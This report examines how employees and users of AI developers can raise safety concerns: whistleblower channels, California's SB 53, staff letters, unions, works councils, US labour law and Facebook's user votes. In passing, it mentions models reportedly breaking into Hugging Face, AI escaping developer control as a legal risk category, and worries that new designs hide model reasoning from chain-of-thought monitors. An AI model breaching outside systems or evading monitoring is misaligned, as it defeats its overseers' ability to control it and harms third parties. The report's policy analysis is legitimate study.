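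The developer must provide "a reasonable internal process" for anonymous disclosures. Every month, it must update the employee who made the disclosure on the status of its investigation and the actions it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing. The quarterly rule means that a safety concern reaches the board even if no one in management thinks it should.

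| | OpenAI, 2024 | OpenAI, 2026: misconduct | OpenAI, 2026: safety concern | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First acknowledgement | No deadline | Within 2 business days | No deadline | No deadline |
| News for the reporter | At OpenAI's discretion | Within 30 days and at the end | At the end of the review | Every month |
| Handling | Investigation of misconduct; other concerns go to the responsible team | Investigation | Review | Investigation |
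| Who sees it at board level | Audit Committee, for some categories | Audit Committee, if serious enough | Safety and Security Committee, if Compliance escalates it | All directors, every quarter, except any accused |

OpenAI's policy doesn't mention the monthly updates or the quarterly reports to directors, though AIWI points out that the company may provide both in practice. The law applies either way, so an employee who qualifies can insist on a monthly update even though the policy only commits OpenAI to telling the employee when the review is over.

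Only a "covered employee" can use the anonymous process, meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents are mainly cases in which a model, or the theft of one, has already caused serious harm. LawAI thinks that most staff whose work relates to safety probably count, but a court may have to decide. An engineer who builds safeguards against biological misuse would almost certainly be covered, but a colleague in payments who read the same test results might not be. Contractors are not covered, although developers often use them to test models.

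The concern must also involve a violation of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The risk must come from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. A cyberattack that a human directs the model to carry out doesn't count, however large. LawAI worries that the threshold will deter people from reporting, because nobody can calculate in advance how many people a new kind of model might hurt.

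Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments to the bill for narrowing who is eligible for protection. An earlier draft, described in LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, protected contractors as well as employees and set the harm threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. The legislature later lowered that threshold but also reduced the number of people protected.

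The protections against retaliation are fairly strong on paper. A covered employee who sues must show that reporting contributed to the company's decision to punish them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. A court can also order it to stop retaliating while the case continues. But an employee needs only good faith to use the internal line, while to sue over retaliation they need "reasonable cause" for their belief, which is harder to establish. LawAI notes that someone could use the line correctly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under this part of the law. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's transparency rules.

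SB 53 also extends an older protection. California already protected any employee who reported a violation of the law to the government or to a superior. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so breaking a framework is now illegal, and the older protection applies to any employee who reports a breach. If an employee thinks the company followed its framework but still made a dangerous choice, SB 53 protects them for reporting it only if they are a covered employee and the danger is catastrophic.

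From January 2027 the Attorney General must publish an annual summary of the reports received from covered employees. The summary will leave out reports made only within the company, which are probably the majority.

European law protects a wider group of people. The EU's Whistleblowing Directive, passed in 2019, covers former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers and shareholders as well as current staff. It protects reports about breaches of EU law, so, like older American laws, it doesn't cover risks that break no law. It protects people who go public only in limited cases, for example when the company and the authorities have failed to act in time, or when the danger to the public is imminent. In November 2025 the EU also launched a secure tool for reporting concerns about AI companies, according to Transformer. Reports made through the tool bypass the developer, so it gives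 staff no say in the company's decisions, but a company has more reason to deal with employees' concerns itself if they can easily go to a regulator.

The United States has no federal whistleblower law specific to AI. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, even when they report a company's failure to respond to a specific danger to the public rather than a violation of law. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which allows the Senate to skip a recorded vote if no senator objects. The bill was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers have lobbied against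 laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets, The Information reported, although Anthropic supported SB 53.

Congress could also replace California's rules. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), a package of federal bills would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. The bill meant to replace these laws would require developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside review. It is unclear whether SB 53's internal reporting line would survive.

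### Do employees use and trust these lines?

No leading developer regularly publishes how many people use its reporting line, how many cases lead to a change or how many of the people who use it later leave. Anthropic has shared some figures informally, as part of an outside review of its scaling policy. In the Netherlands, just over half of the 70 companies in a 2024 comparison published such statistics, so AI developers could publish them too.

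AIWI interviewed current and former insiders for its 2025 campaign, and a large share didn't know about their company's reporting system or didn't understand it. One respondent to an anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using official channels, rather than dismissal. A former insider said that managers automatically learned who had attended training on whistleblowing. AIWI gives no sample size for any of this, and people who distrust their employer are more likely to talk to a whistleblowing charity.

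In 2026 AIWI opened a larger survey to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, with approval from Coventry University's ethics board. The survey covers what staff know about raising concerns, what stops them and how their companies assess what they report. Every question is optional, including the one about where the respondent works. To keep out impostors, AIWI recruits through channels that give it some idea of who people are, asks trivia that only insiders would know and removes contradictory answers. These checks would probably catch casual pranksters but not a determined impostor. AIWI has promised a report but doesn't seem to have published results as of early December 2026. Because respondents are volunteers, even a large survey could show common reasons for silence but not what proportion of staff trust their company's reporting line.

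The documented cases are more encouraging, though they are a very unusual sample. AIWI reviewed more than 70 whistleblowing cases and published 22, six of them about people who gave their names. All six had tried internal channels before going outside the company, and in each case the company changed something. Jack Poulson spent about a month asking questions inside Google about a censored search engine for China before resigning in protest, and Google later ended the project. Shane Jones complained publicly about violent and sexual pictures from Microsoft's image generator, and Microsoft updated some of its safety features.

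People become known as whistleblowers when their concern reaches the public, so the sample leaves out employees who gave up and those whose company quietly fixed the problem. In the six cases, the companies changed course after outside pressure, so the cases are better evidence for going public than for internal reporting lines. Most of them concern older problems in big tech, such as safety at Tesla and Facebook's handling of harm to its users, rather than the dangers of frontier models. Lukasz Krupski, the Tesla employee, won two legal cases and about £10,000 but remains unemployed.

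The other 16 cases reached the press anonymously between March 2025 and February 2026. Six involved OpenAI and five involved xAI. In one, insiders reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests on its main models from months to days. In another, OpenAI's security team reportedly gave a version of ChatGPT access to internal messages and email to try to identify who had leaked to journalists. Although the team was not looking for users of the Integrity Line, the search may still make employees doubt a promise of anonymity.

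A dispute from January 2026 wouldn't reassure them either. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Concerns like hers would probably fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so an employee in a similar position could rely on the law only if they had also reported something illegal.

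Figures from other industries can be misread as showing that internal reporting is especially risky. Three-quarters of the people who received awards from the SEC's whistleblower programme in 2021 had first tried to report internally. In research that AIWI cites, more than nine in ten retaliation cases against companies under federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels. But if most people report internally first, most victims of retaliation will have done so too. To judge the risk, an employee would need to know what share of internal reporters face retaliation, and AI developers don't publish that.

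There is some evidence that internal lines help companies. A 2020 study at George Washington University, which AIWI also cites, covered nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American firms. Firms with more reports tended to pay fewer and smaller government fines and to face fewer major lawsuits. This suggests that a large number of reports isn't a sign of a bad company. It doesn't prove that the reports prevented fines or lawsuits, because well-run firms may both encourage reports and break fewer rules.

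The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine developers on 37 indicators, three of which concern whistleblowing: whether the policy is public, how good it is, and the company's reporting culture and track record. These make up most of the governance section, where Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. The expert panel found Meta's policy reasonable but said the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. The grades are based on public material and the companies' own answers, so they are a poor guide to what staff would say in private.

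### What one report cannot show

Reporting lines work best for faults that one person can witness and someone else can check. If a manager falsifies a test result, one report is enough, no matter how many colleagues know, because the compliance team can compare the result with the raw data.

The engineer's worry about weak safeguards is harder to settle this way, since everyone may have the same test results and still disagree about whether the risk is acceptable. It then matters a great deal whether the engineer is alone or 200 other researchers think the same, but compliance would receive the same report either way. Confidentiality protects the engineer, but it also keeps colleagues from discovering that they agree.

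OpenAI's policy asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether it had good intentions, sound reasoning and proper debate behind it. If so, OpenAI writes, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong." This is a reasonable answer to one dissenter, since any large company makes decisions that some employees oppose. It would be a weak answer if half the safety team objected, but the policy doesn't require Compliance to count how many people share a concern, or the company to reconsider once a certain number do.

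SB 53's quarterly reports could help a little, because directors would see several similar disclosures together. But the directors would still hear only from employees who chose to report. If three employees complain about a model, the directors can't tell whether the rest think it is safe, assume someone else has already spoken up, or don't trust the reporting line.

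## Letters, votes and councils of employees

Employees who sign the same letter can show a company how many of them share a concern, which separate reports to a compliance team can't do. Staff at AI developers have written such letters since 2018, and some are now trying to build permanent bodies to represent them. No leading developer is known to hold a regular staff vote on safety, so these campaigns are the best available guide to how such a vote might turn out.

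| Campaign | Request | Supporters | Top executives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Google should leave a Pentagon drone project | Thousands | Received the letter | Google let the contract lapse |
| Google and OpenAI letter, February 2026 | Both should refuse the military uses that Anthropic had refused | Several hundred | Received the letter | Both made deals with the Pentagon |
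| Google letter, April 2026 | Google should refuse all classified work | More than 600 | Received the letter | Google made the deal |
| Leading the Future, May and June 2026 | OpenAI should clarify its links to a political group | Unknown | Its president was the donor | OpenAI distanced itself and the president stopped giving |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | The US government should help prepare ways to slow AI | 1,134 on the first day | Several signed | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

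### Letters about military work

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. In 2018 Google employees wrote to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to object to the company's part in it. They also asked pointed questions at company meetings and set up an online group to plan protests. Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published a commitment not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. The labour lawyer Kate Andrias argues in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* that this taught tech workers they could influence what their companies build.

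Google removed the commitment from its website in February 2025, according to Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*. Maven continued without Google, and the US military has reportedly used it to choose targets in the Iran war.

The same dispute returned in 2026, when the Pentagon wanted AI developers to permit "any lawful purpose". Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February, a joint letter from Google and OpenAI employees, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asked their companies to refuse too. In April, more than 600 Google employees asked Pichai to reject all classified work, arguing that Google could not otherwise be sure how the military would use its models. OpenAI and Google both made deals with the Pentagon. No chief executive is known to have signed any of the three letters, which is unsurprising, since the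 letters asked the companies' leaders to change their minds.

The signatories may have got some of the wording they wanted. The Pentagon deals reportedly rule out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But the companies have no right to veto how the government uses their models, according to Engadget's *Google's Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*, so they would struggle to enforce those limits.

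It is not obvious why the 2018 letter worked and the 2026 letters didn't. One likely reason is that Google had much more to lose by refusing in 2026. Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and xAI made similar deals, while the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and told defence contractors to stop using its products. Google had also become used to ignoring petitions. In *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (The National, 2026), a Google DeepMind developer said that management had ignored two earlier petitions with hundreds of signatures each, and that the communications team wrote "non-answers" to questions at staff meetings.

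### The president's political donations

OpenAI's staff had more success in a campaign that never became a petition. Leading the Future, which supports pro-AI candidates for Congress, is a super PAC, an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave it $25 million, and the group said they would give another $25 million in 2026. Some employees saw the money as an attempt by OpenAI's leadership to block regulation.

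At a meeting in May 2026, employees pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, to clarify the company's relationship with the political group Leading the Future, according to an employee quoted by Transformer in *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On June 1 the company published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), which says that no outside political group speaks for OpenAI and that the company does not direct Leading the Future. Ten days later Greg Brockman told staff in a Slack message that he felt terrible that the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here", and that he had no plans to donate more. The message became public at the end of September, as Stan recounts in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026).

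Brockman's own explanation makes this the clearest case of staff pressure changing a leader's behaviour. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) also credits the employees. Around the same time, OpenAI itself dropped its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability and endorsed a much stricter one, SB 315. Employees had complained about the first bill, and the timing suggests that their complaints helped, but OpenAI could have had other reasons.

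Some doubt remains about how far OpenAI moved. An executive at a group affiliated with Leading the Future told Transformer that OpenAI was one of his funders, but OpenAI and Leading the Future deny this. In July, seven OpenAI employees went beyond persuasion and gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that supports candidates who favour tighter safety rules, according to Fearn's *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (2026).

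### Pacing the Frontier

The largest letter about safety itself appeared on July 28, 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the automation of AI research, in case the world needs them, but did not ask any company to slow down at the time. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

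akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a saved copy of the public list, shows that 1,134 people had signed by the end of the first day, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Of the signatories, 267, almost a quarter, signed anonymously, even though several of their own leaders had signed the request. Some may have wanted to avoid publicity. A secret ballot would probably attract people who would not sign a public letter.

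The share of employees who signed is harder to work out. Andrew Trask divided each company's signatures that evening by its number of employees on LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. The DeepMind figure is probably too high, because the signatures include people from elsewhere in Google. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher who signed, later guessed that the letter had reached 8–10% of all employees at frontier developers. The list had grown to nearly 1,400 names by then, but her estimate also seems to assume a much smaller workforce than Trask's.

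Most employees didn't sign the letter, and nobody knows what they think. Some may have disagreed, while others may have been too busy or may never have seen it. A company would learn more from a vote in which employees could answer "no" as well as "yes".

The letter's wording was mild enough to attract people who disagreed about how urgent the danger was. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it was about as strong as it could be without losing important signatories. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, thought it still understated the danger. Anyone drafting a question for a staff vote would face the same choice. A vague question can win a large majority but commit the company to very little. A request to delay a particular model might win fewer votes, but it would be much easier to check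 whether the company had complied.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, but this was a small concession because the letter asked the government to act. Pressure on the companies themselves grew in September, when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the letter, publicly resigned and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Employees at several developers then urged their executives to pause. Within days, Sam Altman told OpenAI staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, according to The Irish Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

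Staff pressure may have contributed to these statements, but the executives were also responding to the Hugging Face incident and worldwide attention to Coxon's resignation. Altman's offer depended on what other companies did. So far, employees seem to have succeeded most often when the company had little to lose by agreeing or when its leaders already partly agreed. Maven is the main exception, and Google later abandoned the promise it made as a result.

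### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had pushed the company to preserve its ability to monitor models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. They worried about new designs that would do more of this reasoning internally, where people can't read it.

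The dismissals followed an investigation into a leak. On September 1 The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's security team later asked the three to unlock their personal phones. It suspected them of leaking to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research. Greenblatt was also helping METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigate the Hugging Face incident. The security team found that some of the three had used disappearing messages in their chats with him on the encrypted messaging app Signal, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

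OpenAI says its investigation found that the three had broken "clear policies for handling sensitive information", and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. It says Signal was not an approved way to communicate, although this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also referred to another breach of trust but did not explain it publicly.

The researchers deny leaking anything confidential, and Greenblatt denies passing confidential information to reporters. Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, says he followed the company's existing rules while it was still writing new ones for the investigation. Balesni was working on an agreement between companies to keep models monitorable. He says that board members and senior executives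 knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents outside the company. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says that she had asked OpenAI to remove this access, and that she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. OpenAI later said that her access itself was not the problem.

The three say they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled. OpenAI may have legal or privacy reasons for saying so little, but without its evidence outsiders can't tell whether it had good grounds.

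Their letter recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to place independent auditors inside the company, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and let researchers discuss safety openly with outside experts. OpenAI told staff that it "strongly agreed". It has since announced a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood assessed its safety systems, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

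The three seem to have been put at risk by working with outsiders under rules that the two sides understood differently, not by signing a letter. By the time they left, 394 OpenAI employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and none is known to have lost their job for it. Members of any staff body that advises on safety will sometimes need an outside expert to check what the company tells them, so they would need written rules on whom they may talk to, what they may share and which channels they may use. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi considers clear rules an early test of whether OpenAI can repair the damage.

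Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but three sudden dismissals in a small field probably did have that effect. Google has also dismissed employees who protested, including 28 in 2024 after protests against Project Nimbus, a cloud and AI contract with the Israeli government. A DeepMind researcher of Palestinian origin is suing the company and says it dismissed him for protesting about similar work. Google disputes this. His case appears in tportal's *Pobuna u Googleovu AI carstvu*.

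### The union at Google DeepMind

Employees at Google DeepMind in London hope to form the first recognised union at a frontier AI developer. In spring 2026, the Communication Workers Union's members at the company voted on whether to request recognition, and 98% of those who voted were in favour. Only existing members could vote, so the result doesn't show what most staff want.

The employees want Google to stop the Israeli and US militaries from using its AI. They also want it to restore the weapons commitment, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. Some have discussed a "research strike", in which they would stop improving products such as Gemini.

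Google DeepMind refused to recognise the union voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service. A union official said that management left the talks to human resources staff, who treated them as a box-ticking exercise. The company says it acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides. On November 12 the Communication Workers Union and a second union, Unite, applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that decides whether a union has enough support for a formal ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) puts the number of staff involved at about 1,000. On December 1, Steinhorn, in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026), put it at 1,200 and expected a vote soon.

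If the union wins recognition, Google will have to negotiate with it, which goes beyond a non-binding voice. But the legal duty covers only pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree to discuss more, and management has already argued that it excludes contracts and technologies, so the union could still only make requests about model safety. It would have some advantages over a petition, because it would have elected representatives, lawyers and regular meetings with management, and would still exist after the first refusal. The right to refuse certain projects might be easier to win than a ban on military customers, since it concerns what an employee can be made to do at work.

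Employees have already had some effect with a narrower complaint, about contract clauses that bar them from criticising the company. Changing these clauses would cost Google far less than giving up a Pentagon deal. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who had helped with the union campaign, resigned over military contracts and published the clause in DeepMind's employment agreement, which applies for life. *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (Spider's Web, 2026) reports that other employees campaigned against such clauses in November. According to Steinhorn, the company is now looking to amend existing contracts.

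Other unions may find it easier to reach Google's British staff. New rules on union access to workplaces took effect in 2026, and within days a third union, Prospect, secured an agreement to speak to Google employees, according to Law360's *Google Inks Deal With Prospect Union Under New UK Rules*.

### German works councils

Germany gives employees a standing voice that doesn't depend on a union. Under its Works Constitution Act, employees in any workplace with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council, normally for four years. The employer pays the council's costs and can dismiss its members only in exceptional circumstances. Senior executives cannot vote or stand for election.

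The council's power depends on the subject. Before an employer changes how people work, it must tell the council and discuss the likely effects on staff early enough to take account of the council's suggestions. The employer can go ahead even if the council objects. For some other decisions, such as introducing software that can monitor employees, the employer needs the council's agreement or a ruling from a conciliation board. Since 2021 the Act has explicitly covered plans to use AI at work, and it lets the council bring in an expert at the employer's expense when it has to assess an AI system.

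These rights concern the effects of technology on the company's own staff, so they would help little with most questions about model safety. A works council could ask how an AI tool will change engineers' jobs, but it would have no clear right to be consulted about whether the tool could help someone outside the company make a virus.

German companies with more than 100 permanent employees must have an economic committee, which might give employees a voice in safety decisions. The works council appoints its members. Management must inform the committee about the company's finances, production plans and other matters that could seriously affect employees' interests, which could arguably include a release that might lead to huge lawsuits. But management can withhold information that would endanger trade secrets, and a committee at an American developer's German subsidiary would be talking to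 local managers who don't decide when to release models.

The procedure may therefore be more useful to AI developers than the list of subjects. Works council members have fixed terms, learn about plans in advance, can get expert help and have special protection from dismissal. They also have a legal duty to keep trade secrets, which answers an obvious objection to showing employees' representatives unpublished test results.

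### Plans for a staff body in the United States

The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff is the closest thing to a standing organisation for employees across American developers. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it in September 2026, just after Coxon resigned. It aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments, and encourages those who stay in their jobs to think about how to use their influence. It has no formal role at any developer, so companies don't have to meet or answer it.

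The blog Astral Codex Ten has proposed a staff union or "research council" inside each developer. Employees could start one without an official election or the company's approval. It could demand information about how much computing power goes to safety work, or check whether the company has brought in the independent evaluators it promised. Employees who trust their leaders might still want such a body, since a company's promise is more believable when someone inside will complain publicly if the company breaks it.

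The blog also suggests that councils at different companies could coordinate. If OpenAI said it had to build a less monitorable model because Anthropic would otherwise do so first, the OpenAI council could ask its counterpart at Anthropic to refuse the same work. Executives who made such an agreement could face antitrust problems. The blog argues that employees would have more freedom, but acknowledges that this example might be borderline legal, especially if the two companies' leaders were secretly behind it.

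The crisis at OpenAI in November 2023 led to a more modest proposal. After the board dismissed Altman, at least 743 of 750 employees signed a letter that in effect threatened to quit unless he returned, and the board agreed to bring him back. Meadvin and Barek blamed the board's lack of contact with staff in *The OpenAI Drama Shows We've Entered the Age of the Employee*, and suggested that companies create an employee advisory role to the board. An adviser could at least have warned the directors how employees would react.

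The 2023 letter also suggests that a staff vote might not favour caution. Employees united to overrule the board of a nonprofit whose job was to put its mission before profit. Many employees own stock, and a vote to delay a model could cost them money. A staff vote would show what employees are willing to support, which may differ from what the safety specialists among them believe.

### Which staff action US law protects

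The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector employees when they act together for "mutual aid or protection", even if they have no union. Lawyers call this concerted activity, and two people can be enough. A company that dismisses employees for it breaks the law. The Act does not cover supervisors, managers or independent contractors, so a senior researcher who directs a team may have no protection.

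The action must also relate to the employees' interests as employees. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that political campaigns outside the workplace can qualify, but that the connection to those interests can become too weak. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, took a narrow view of what qualifies in *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004). Two nurses had called a state hotline to report that a nursing home was dangerously hot. The Board held that the Act didn't protect them, because they had acted for the residents rather than for themselves or their colleagues.

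AI employees who warn that a model could help terrorists are in a similar position to the nurses. Pointing out that a catastrophe would also kill the company's staff doesn't obviously help. Astral Codex Ten, which is not a legal authority, says that a danger to everyone would count as a workplace issue only if it harmed working conditions more than it harmed everything else.

However, many safety demands affect working conditions. Employees could complain that the safety team is too small for its workload, that people are punished for reporting concerns, or that automated AI research will eliminate their jobs. They are much more likely to be protected if they organise around these complaints. If they campaign only on risks to the public, the company may be free to dismiss them unless another law, such as California's whistleblower rules, protects them.

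Even where the Act applies, it may not help quickly. Andrias points out that employers can delay union recognition for months or years with legal challenges, and that the penalties for illegally firing organisers are very weak. The Act also does not require a company to bargain with anyone other than its own employees, although contractors and suppliers do much of the work behind an AI model.

### When the company sets up the committee

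Section 8(a)(2) of the Act could make it illegal for a developer to create a safety committee and invite employees to join. In the 1930s many employers set up "company unions" that they controlled to keep independent unions out, so Congress banned employers from dominating or financially supporting a labor organization. The Act defines that term broadly, to include any employee committee that exists at least partly to deal with the employer about grievances, pay, hours or conditions of work.

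The Board has applied this rule to committees that looked harmless. In *Electromation* (1992), it ordered a manufacturer to disband committees it had set up with employees to discuss issues such as absenteeism and pay. A year later, it ruled against DuPont's joint committees on workplace safety and fitness. Employees on these committees made proposals that managers accepted or rejected, which the Board regarded as dealing with the employer. It allowed DuPont's safety conferences, where employees shared experiences and ideas without making proposals as a group.

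A company that must answer its employees' proposals with reasons is "dealing with" them, as the Board uses the term. In *Crown Cork & Seal* (2001), by contrast, the Board allowed committees that could make certain decisions themselves, because they were exercising management's power rather than making proposals to management. An employer-run committee may therefore be on safer legal ground if it can make some decisions than if it can only advise, which is a problem for a non-binding channel.

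The problems raised by a staff vote on model safety would depend on who ran it. Suppose OpenAI's researchers organised their own vote on whether the next model was safe to release. Section 8(a)(2) wouldn't be an issue, because the company would have no part in the vote. But the question concerns the public, so the organisers might have no protection if OpenAI dismissed them. They would be more likely to be protected if they asked whether the safety team had enough people to test the model properly.

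If OpenAI ran the vote itself and asked only about the danger to the public, the legal risk would probably be low. Each employee would answer individually, as in an opinion survey, and public danger isn't one of the subjects in the Act's definition. The risk would rise if OpenAI created a permanent council to turn the results into proposals, chose its members and let it discuss staffing or discipline. A company therefore has the least freedom to set up a committee on the subjects where employees have the best protection.

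A developer could avoid much of this by letting employees create the council, elect its members and write its rules. The Act allows an employer to pay staff for time they spend meeting with it during working hours, so members wouldn't have to do all the council's work in their spare time. The developer could also promise in employment contracts not to punish anyone for how they vote or campaign on public safety, which would protect employees where the Act may not. If the developer set up the council itself and the Board objected, the Board would usually order it to disband the council, which would do the developer little harm but deprive employees of their channel.

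## Votes and feedback by users

An online service can put a question to all its users at once, and the labour law that complicates a staff committee doesn't apply to a user vote. No leading AI developer is known to have held a user vote on safety. Facebook ran the fullest trial of user voting at a technology company so far, letting users vote on its terms of service and privacy policy from 2009 to 2012.

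### Facebook's three votes

Facebook's user votes grew out of a protest against a change to its terms in February 2009, which let it keep using people's information after they had left the site. About 150,000 users joined a group opposing the change, and Facebook withdrew the new terms, according to *88% of Facebook Users Oppose Changes to Privacy Policy and Voting Rights*, a notice from the American privacy organisation EPIC. The chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, then offered users a say in future changes. Facebook also planned a user council of people who had left the most insightful comments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook gives users a chance to govern the site* (2009).

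*A Democracy called Facebook?* by Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos describes Facebook's procedure for user votes. Facebook posted a draft and took comments on it, officially for 30 days but sometimes for only seven or 14. If the draft attracted 7,000 comments, users had seven days to vote on it. DW's *Facebook to end user vote* (2012) adds that the comments had to be "substantive". The result was binding if at least 30% of active users (those who had logged in during the previous 30 days) voted. Otherwise it was advisory.

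Facebook published 12 drafts under this system and put three of them to a vote. No vote came close to the quorum, so the system was non-binding in practice.

| Vote | What users chose between | Ballots | Turnout | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | New terms or the old ones | More than 600,000 | About 0.3% | 74% for the new terms | Adopted the new terms |
| June 2012 | Revised terms and privacy policy or the existing ones | 342,632 | About 0.04% | 87% for the existing texts | Adopted the revision |
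| December 2012 | A further revision, which also ended voting, or the existing texts | 668,872 | Under 0.07% | 88% for the existing texts | Adopted the revision and ended voting |

Facebook skipped the comment stage for the first vote but publicised the ballot heavily. It showed users 60 million advertisements for the vote and a video of Zuckerberg explaining it, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Voters Approve New TOS*. Turnout was about a hundredth of the quorum. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* that Facebook had decided to ignore the 30% rule and treat the result as valid.

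Facebook's June 2012 vote took place because the privacy activist Max Schrems had set up a website that helped people post the 7,000 comments needed to trigger it. Most voters wanted to keep the existing documents, but Facebook adopted the changes anyway. In its announcement, reprinted in Benton's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*, Facebook called the result advisory and wrote that it had "considered a number of factors" in its decision, without naming any of them.

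In December Facebook combined its proposal to end voting with new message filters and the sharing of data with Instagram, which it had recently bought. Users could only accept or reject the whole package. EPIC reported 589,141 votes against it and 79,731 in favour, but the result would have been binding only if about 318 million people had voted.

Facebook waived its quorum when voters agreed with the company and applied it when they didn't. Voters had little power because the company could choose when to apply the rule.

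### Why so few people voted

Most users probably didn't care very much about Facebook's 2009 vote, which had a turnout of only 0.3% despite heavy advertising. The Los Angeles Times pointed out that the vote asked people to compare two long legal documents that covered much of the same ground. Working out the differences took about an hour, even with a third document that Facebook had written to explain them, and few people would do that for a website's small print.

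Others never heard about the votes. Engelmann and colleagues analysed 5,269 comments that users posted around the final vote and found many complaints about poor notice. Some people discovered Facebook's email in a spam folder after voting had closed. Facebook knew a better way to encourage voting but didn't use it for its own votes. In an experiment on 61 million users during the 2010 congressional elections, its messages had raised turnout, and showing people that their friends had voted worked much better than simply giving them information.

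EPIC also objected to the one-week voting period and the 30% quorum (Weiss, 2012, *Facebook User Policy Vote Ends With a Whimper*). More time and better publicity would have helped, but not enough to reach the quorum, since even ten times the 2009 turnout would have been about 3%. As Facebook grew, the number of people needed for a quorum rose from 60 million to more than 300 million. Facebook's general counsel, Ted Ullyot, said in 2009 that the company would consider a lower quorum (InternetNews, *Facebook Adopting New Usage Policies*), but it was still 30% three years later.

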